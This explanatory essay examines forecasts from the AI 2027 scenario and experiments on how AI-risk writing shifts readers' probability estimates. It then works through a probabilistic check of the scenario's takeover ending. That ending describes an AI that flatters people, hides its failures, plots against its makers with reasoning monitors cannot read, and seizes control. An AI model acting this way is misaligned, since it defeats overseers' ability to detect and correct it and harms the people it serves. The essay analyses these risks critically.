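Giving three dates per person makes it much harder to confuse a median with a mode. It also shows that people who work closely together can disagree by decades about how late AI might arrive, which a single story would not show.

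Then the forecasts moved sharply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026 that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI's effect did not reach that level until five months later. At the end of 2025, reality had been behind the scenario on this measure. In August, Kokotajlo had forecast a less than 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

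All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. When the scenario came out, 2027 was only the single most likely year. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

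The title is again less qualified than the text. According to the title, the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen "in 2027 After All", but the text below it says the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors also urge companies and governments to bring about such a slowdown. If that happens and 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, the forecast will not have been wrong, but many people who saw only the title will think it was.

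Low odds for a scenario's exact path do not refute its headline outcome, because other paths can lead to the same outcome. The exact path of *AI 2027* has already failed, because a programming score and several other numbers missed their dates. Its authors nevertheless became more confident that AI would overtake human researchers in 2027, because new evidence pointed to the same result by a slightly different route. To reject that result, a reader has to dispute the evidence about the speed of AI research. Believing that the AI would then take over requires separate reasons.

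## Have these techniques been tested on long AI narratives?

Apparently no one has tested these techniques on long AI narratives. Searches of the web and of arXiv, a large archive of research papers, found no experiment in which people read a long AI scenario and then applied a debiasing technique to it. The search terms covered readers of *AI 2027*, viewers of videos about it, and stories of AI takeover. The searches did not cover news reports or the medical database PubMed, so they could have missed a trial described only there.

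The closest studies measured how people react to articles, talks, arguments and short stories, mostly about AI. In a few, people also saw counterarguments, split the question into steps, or debated someone who disagreed.

### How far AI-risk material moves people

*Paper summary* describes a study in which Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people a news article or video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory's follow-up tested seven other items on 350 Americans in April 2023. The average rose by 4 to 11 percentage points after every item, and the largest rise followed an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*.

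Neither study had a control group. That is a serious weakness when people answer the same question twice within minutes, because they may guess what the researchers hope to see or may think harder the second time.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and answered again. As a control, one argument said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, though the poll introduced it as a threat to humanity like the others. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% did not change it. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points. The music argument was among the worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling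 of the eleven. How compelling readers find a scenario may therefore be a poor guide to its probability.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have had a larger effect. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand from colleagues and AI safety researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, among the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

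The rise in the median overstates how much people's answers changed. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are the midpoints of those ranges, so the smallest possible rise was 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. People were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so 70% is not their estimate of what will happen.

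Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The newcomers may have been learning good arguments that the experts already knew, but they would also have changed their estimates more if the arguments were persuasive but wrong. The study had no control group, and Soares co-wrote both the study and the book.

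Readers' views changed less in the experiments that compared different texts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each a short text. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. Another was a magazine article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their opinions barely shifted, and the vivid scenario's effect was not clearly different from the magazine article's.

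This is the closest thing to a controlled test of an AI scenario, but it was too small to settle much. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. An experiment with groups that size reliably detects only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, whereas the average effect of film, television and radio stories on beliefs is about 0.32. Some of these readers were certainly counterarguing. When asked what was wrong with the text, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

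A much larger experiment tested whether an early date makes a forecast more alarming. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth saw no date. The dates hardly changed people's views about when automation would come or what governments should do. Worry about losing jobs rose modestly across the three dated groups combined, but only the 2060 forecast raised it significantly by itself, perhaps because it was easier to believe. A scenario with a startling date in its title may get more attention without much changing when its readers expect the events to happen.

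### Stories, attitudes and probabilities

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used the longest reading. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that a single session could change opinions at all, the researchers also had 100 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks, and kept the 97 who passed a comprehension test. The other packets in the study were seven or eight pages long.

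After reading about the risks, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about losing control of AI, the fear behind most AI takeover stories. The researchers compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and nobody gave a probability.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two controlled experiments on stories about the future, with 1,007 and 894 people. Participants wrote a story about their own lives with help from an AI system, which took about six minutes in the first experiment. One topic was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, and the other was a cyberattack on satellites, so neither experiment tested stories about AI. Control groups read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system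 to write about something unrelated.

Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, and raised support for related policies by 0.16 and 0.54. The effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the issue, as at Harvard. Feeling close to a risk is different from thinking it likely, and the writers had learned nothing new about how often satellites are attacked. This is also a concern for premortems and retellings, since people who write out a failure in detail may come to feel closer to it too.

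Stories can also change which dangers come to mind. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people who read stories named a wider variety of harms than a control group, and those who also discussed the stories named the widest variety. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which was 2.3 for the control group, 2.9 for people who only read and 3.7 for those who also discussed the stories. This is the same variety as answers spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm. According to support theory, a longer list of harms should make harm in general seem more likely, but the reported results cover only variety.

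Some studies measured concern or willingness to act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories of existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about AI's present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising the public, and jobs and children were the best. Neither result can be used as a probability estimate, because a reader might think extinction fairly likely and still be more willing to campaign about jobs.

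None of these studies combined a control group, a story about AI and a probability:

| Study | What people saw | Control group | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis, in *Paper summary* | Article or video | None | Probability |
| AI Impacts | Argument | An argument about music | Probability |
| Kestin and Soares | Talk and questioning | None | Probability, confidence and priority |
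| Field | Short excerpt, sometimes from a scenario | Magazine article | Agreement with statements |
| UC Merced | Short forecast with a date | No date | Worry, expected dates and policy views |
| Hou and colleagues | Articles about severe risks | None for these articles | Attitudes |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Personal story, not about AI | Expert's story, or unrelated writing | Closeness and policy views |

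### Where people used something like these techniques

AI Impacts came closest to testing a list of objections, in some polls that printed counterarguments under each argument. In those polls, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. In polls without counterarguments, slightly more people raised their estimate than lowered it. This fits the finding that listing ways to fail lowers confidence, but it compares separate polls, and the figures for those with counterarguments cover only 40 people. A commenter suggested printing a reply under each counterargument and wondered whether that would reverse the effect again, which would mean that people's estimates depend mainly on which side they read last.

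Everyone in the Harvard audience heard the counterarguments, and estimates still rose. There was no comparison audience that heard only the talk, so it is unclear whether Kestin's questions limited the increase or made Soares more convincing by giving him something to answer.

For decomposition, the best evidence is still the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's long report. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that the survey included a warning about the multiple-stage fallacy and a question about whether the estimate they got by multiplying the step probabilities differed from their direct estimate. The superforecasters first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team and revised their forecasts. The final figures therefore mix the effects of decomposition, the warning and the discussion, and no comparison group read the report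 without splitting its argument into steps.

The superforecasters' answers to a separate question implied a higher risk. Their median estimates were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1% chance they gave to all six of Carlsmith's premises being true. The later deadline could explain the gap, since Carlsmith's premises only cover the period to 2070.

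Structured debate has had the longest trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the questions that divided them. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Outside events contributed to that fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates cited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public as a reason.

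Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the stalemate. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5.

An earlier and larger tournament had the same result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. The discussion may have been limited, however. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that replies usually took more than a week, and that by then they had forgotten nearly everything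 except their own notes.

The institute also found by accident that question format strongly affected people's answers. When it asked the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower, according to a 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* That is about 1 in 15 million. The odds version apparently came with examples of very rare events, which could account for much of the difference. Either way, many people had no settled estimate to report. The frequency question about 1,000 imagined futures also suggests a scale to respondents, on which 5% is 50 futures and 1 in 15 million is far less than one.

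Premortems and rival retellings seem to lack even this much evidence on AI-risk material.

### How a long scenario differs from a laboratory task

| | Typical experiment | A scenario such as *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One sentence to about nine pages | Up to several hours of reading |
| Linked claims | Often two, rarely more than six | Dozens of dated events |
| Author | Researchers who wrote or chose the text for a test | Forecasters who believe the broad argument |
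| Reader's prior views | Weak or none | Often strong |
| Delay | Minutes between reading and judging | Months before a reader may use the estimate, and years before anyone knows the outcome |

A good result for *AI 2027* differs from one for the Linda problem, which has a single right answer. Some of the confidence readers gain from the scenario may be justified, because experts wrote it. According to *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists. A technique that removed all of that confidence would overcorrect.

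Decomposition is the technique most affected by the number of linked claims, because errors in the same direction compound with every step. Readers also have to decide which of a story's dozens of events count as steps, and no experiment has measured how well people do that.

Length is the bigger obstacle for frequency formats, which work best when people see both statements. After two hours with a scenario, the reader remembers a single history and has to reconstruct the shorter statement from memory.

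The author's expertise matters most for premortems and lists of objections, because these depend on what the reader knows. The engineers who looked for risks in the torpedo plan knew their field. Most readers of *AI 2027* know less about AI than its authors, who will have dealt with many of the objections that come easily to mind. A reader who struggles to find other objections may conclude that the scenario is sound, like the students who became surer of a war's outcome after struggling to list ten alternatives.

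For assigned critics, the main difference is the reader's prior views. Critics improved the plans of students given a business case, who had no reputation or long-held opinion to defend. People who already had firm views on AI risk argued for weeks and hardly changed their minds. Critics may therefore help newcomers more, though newcomers are also the most easily swayed by a bad criticism.

A retelling suffers most from delay. In experiments on false information, the correction often follows within minutes. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project's version with competing AIs followed in 2026. Someone who read both when they came out had months to repeat the first story to friends and interpret the news through it before reading the second.

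## How would a reader check one AI scenario with these methods?

In December 2026, a reader might judge the race ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, a committee votes to keep using OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against the company. By 2030 Agent-4's successors run the world, and they kill almost everyone.

Two imaginary readers, one cautious and one confident, can check this story by combining several of the techniques. Their probabilities are only illustrative. No trial has validated the combined procedure, so it is best used to help readers find out what they believe and why.

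### A claim and a first guess

The readers need a claim precise enough to judge, so they choose to judge whether, by the end of 2035, AI systems with goals of their own will control the world and people will be unable to take that control back. They set the deadline five years later than the story's because the same outcome could arrive more slowly.

The claim does not include extinction. Lifland told AXRP that keeping people alive would require very little from a misaligned AI, so a reader who wants the probability of extinction has to multiply the claim's probability by the probability of extinction if the claim is true.

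Before doing any arithmetic, each reader writes down two guesses, one for the story's path and one for the claim. The cautious reader writes 5% and 10%, and the confident reader 45% and 55%.

Details of the scenario have already turned out wrong, so the readers judge a shortened version that keeps only the events its ending depends on.

### Load-bearing steps and decorative detail

To find those events, a reader can replace a detail with a likely alternative and ask how much the probability of the headline outcome changes. If it hardly changes, the detail matters little to that outcome. The AI Futures Project's notes, printed alongside the story, and Lifland's comments on AXRP can help with this.

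| Detail in the story | If it were different | Role |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot read the AI's reasoning | They would notice its plotting much more easily | Load-bearing |
| The committee votes 6–4 to continue | Any majority would do, but a vote to stop would change the ending | The decision is load-bearing, the count decorative |
| China steals an earlier model, Agent-2, in February 2027 | Another close rival could create the same pressure to continue | Replaceable |
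| Agent-5 is a brilliant persuader | The story would still work if it were only as good as a typical lobbyist | Decorative |
| The AI uses biological weapons in 2030 | By then it could keep control without them | Decorative for takeover |

How broadly a reader describes each step also affects the probability. In the story, people cannot follow the AI's reasoning because it thinks in long lists of numbers instead of words. According to the project, an artificial language, or English that training had made misleadingly innocent, would have much the same effect. This step therefore requires only that people can't follow the reasoning, whatever the cause. A reader who made the lists of numbers a separate step would get too low a probability.

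Some details stay in a scenario only because they were hard to change. OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. Lifland told AXRP that the race looked closer by the time of publication, but that changing OpenBrain's lead would have affected the whole story. The readers therefore assume a close race, which could make the AI either harder or easier to stop.

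### Five steps and two readers

Each probability is conditional on the steps above it.

| Step | Cautious reader | Confident reader |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027 | 50% | 75% |
| Within a year, AI progress is more than three times its historical rate | 60% | 80% |
| The leading AI secretly works against its makers | 25% | 75% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 40% | 80% |
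| It takes control by the end of 2030 | 50% | 75% |
| All five | 1.5% | 27% |

For the timing step, both readers start from the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Several of their methods give dates close to the deadline, so a delay of a few months could make the step fail. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. People's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028.

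Each reader also has to allow for a deliberate slowdown, which the forecast leaves out. The cautious reader takes "probably" to mean 55% and puts the chance of no slowdown at 90%, so the combined probability is about 50%. The confident reader uses 80% and 95%, which gives about 75%.

"Rapid acceleration" is too vague to judge, so the readers take a threshold from a pilot survey. METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. Even the cautious reader gives this step 60%, because Anthropic's pace may already have doubled.

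The misalignment step also needs careful wording. In the story, Agent-3 flatters people and hides its failures, but the plotting against the company begins with Agent-4. A reader who asks only whether AI will sometimes be dishonest might answer 95%, which is far too high for this step, because the later steps depend on plotting.

There is little evidence to settle this step. Lifland told AXRP that the team had models of timing but nothing similar for alignment. The team made the scenario's AI misaligned partly because misalignment was its median view from the start. Lifland was "generally confused" about how likely alignment was to go well.

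To judge whether anyone would stop the AI, the readers must imagine a company that has already trained a plotting AI, perhaps because its oversight was weak. The confident reader expects such a company to overlook or dismiss the warning signs, especially with rivals close behind. The cautious reader thinks the government could shut the AI down and use a rival company's AI instead, as it does in the AI Futures Project's retelling with three competing companies.

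The last step depends partly on how soon superintelligence follows. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave a median of about a year from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, with wide error margins. By August 2026, Lifland's median was two years from a somewhat weaker coding system, and he gave about a one in five chance that it would take more than ten. In the story, the AI then waits more than two years, until its robots and factories can run without people. Lifland said the authors had no strong view on the length of that wait. The cautious reader's 50% mostly reflects the risk that 2030 is too early.

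The confident reader's product is 18 times the cautious reader's. Misalignment contributes most to the gap, because their estimates differ by a factor of three, compared with two for stopping the AI and 1.5 or less for each of the other steps. Changing only the misalignment estimate to the confident reader's 75% would raise the cautious reader's product from 1.5% to 4.5%. Changing only the timing estimate would raise it to 2.3%, so agreeing about 2027 would bring the two readers only slightly closer on takeover.

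The confident reader also has to reconcile 27% with a first guess of 45%. Keeping 45% would require an average probability of about 85% per step. The reader decides that 85% is too high for the misalignment step, given how little evidence there is, and accepts 27%. The cautious reader checks for step probabilities that are too low, finds none, and keeps 1.5%.

### Other routes, counted in 1,000 futures

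AI could still take control by 2035 even if one of the five steps failed. For example, a superhuman AI researcher might arrive in 2029, a pause might end, or a rival's AI might be the one that plots. The readers sort 1,000 imagined futures by the first step that fails, then estimate how many in each group end in takeover anyway.

| First step to fail | Cautious: futures | Cautious: takeover by 2035 | Confident: futures | Confident: takeover by 2035 |
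|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the path happens | 15 | 15 | 270 | 270 |
| No superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | 500 | 30 | 250 | 100 |
| Progress does not become three times as fast | 200 | 10 | 150 | 45 |
| The leading AI does not plot | 225 | 9 | 150 | 15 |
| People stop the AI | 45 | 9 | 90 | 27 |
| The AI has not taken control by the end of 2030 | 15 | 3 | 90 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 76 | 1,000 | 493 |

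The cautious reader therefore puts the claim at about 8% and the confident reader at about 49%. Both figures are close to their first guesses of 10% and 55%, but their estimates for the path have fallen much further. Both readers had apparently given the path some of the probability that belonged to other routes.

### Three explanations of failure

Next, the readers imagine that it is the end of 2035 and people are still in control. They write three short accounts of why:

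1. AI replaced the human researchers in 2027, but there were too few chips for all the experiments it wanted to run. Progress never became three times as fast.
2. The AI's reasoning stayed readable. Monitors found it planning, in plain English, to sabotage its successor, and the company went back to an older model.
3. The leading AI tried to take control, but governments and other companies had capable AI of their own. They fixed weaknesses in their software early and contained the attack.

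An account should change a step's probability only if it describes something the reader had not already allowed for. The confident reader had already considered a shortage of chips. In the story, OpenBrain's AI workforce matches 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, partly because experiments need so much computing power. The reader therefore leaves the acceleration step at 80%.

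This reader had pictured the ambiguous warning signs in the story and hadn't considered that people might be able to read the AI's reasoning. The reader now gives that a 50% chance, and puts the chance that the AI goes unstopped at 60% if people can read its reasoning and still 80% if they can't. The average is 70%, so the estimate for that step falls from 80% to 70%.

The third account resembles Buterin's objection, which works only if the defenders have AI they can trust. The confident reader thinks there is a 40% chance they will, and that it would halve the AI's chance of taking control. The probability of the takeover step falls from 75% to 60%, and that of the path from 27% to 19%. Better defences would help on the other routes too, so the reader also reduces the chance of takeover on each of them by a fifth. The total for the claim falls from 49% to 39%.

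The cautious reader's low estimates already reflected all three accounts, so lowering the estimates again would count the same doubts twice. This reader would learn more from the reverse exercise, especially from explaining how a company could train a plotting AI without realising it.

### Two numbers, and a weak point

| | Exact path, first guess | Exact path, final | Headline outcome, first guess | Headline outcome, final |
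|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reader | 5% | 1.5% | 10% | 8% |
| Confident reader | 45% | 19% | 55% | 39% |

The final figures can look better founded than they are, particularly for takeover, the headline outcome. The cautious reader spent most of the time on five steps that lead to takeover in 15 futures out of 1,000. Quick guesses about other routes added another 61, and nearly half of those came from a single guess that takeover has a 6% chance if the superhuman AI researcher arrives after 2027 or not at all.

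If that guess should be 15%, takeover happens in another 45 futures, three times as many as on the exact path, and the headline figure rises from 8% to 12%. *AI 2027* is little help here because it covers only an early arrival. The cautious reader would do better to split the late-arrival route into steps too, perhaps using a scenario in which AI automates research in the early 2030s.
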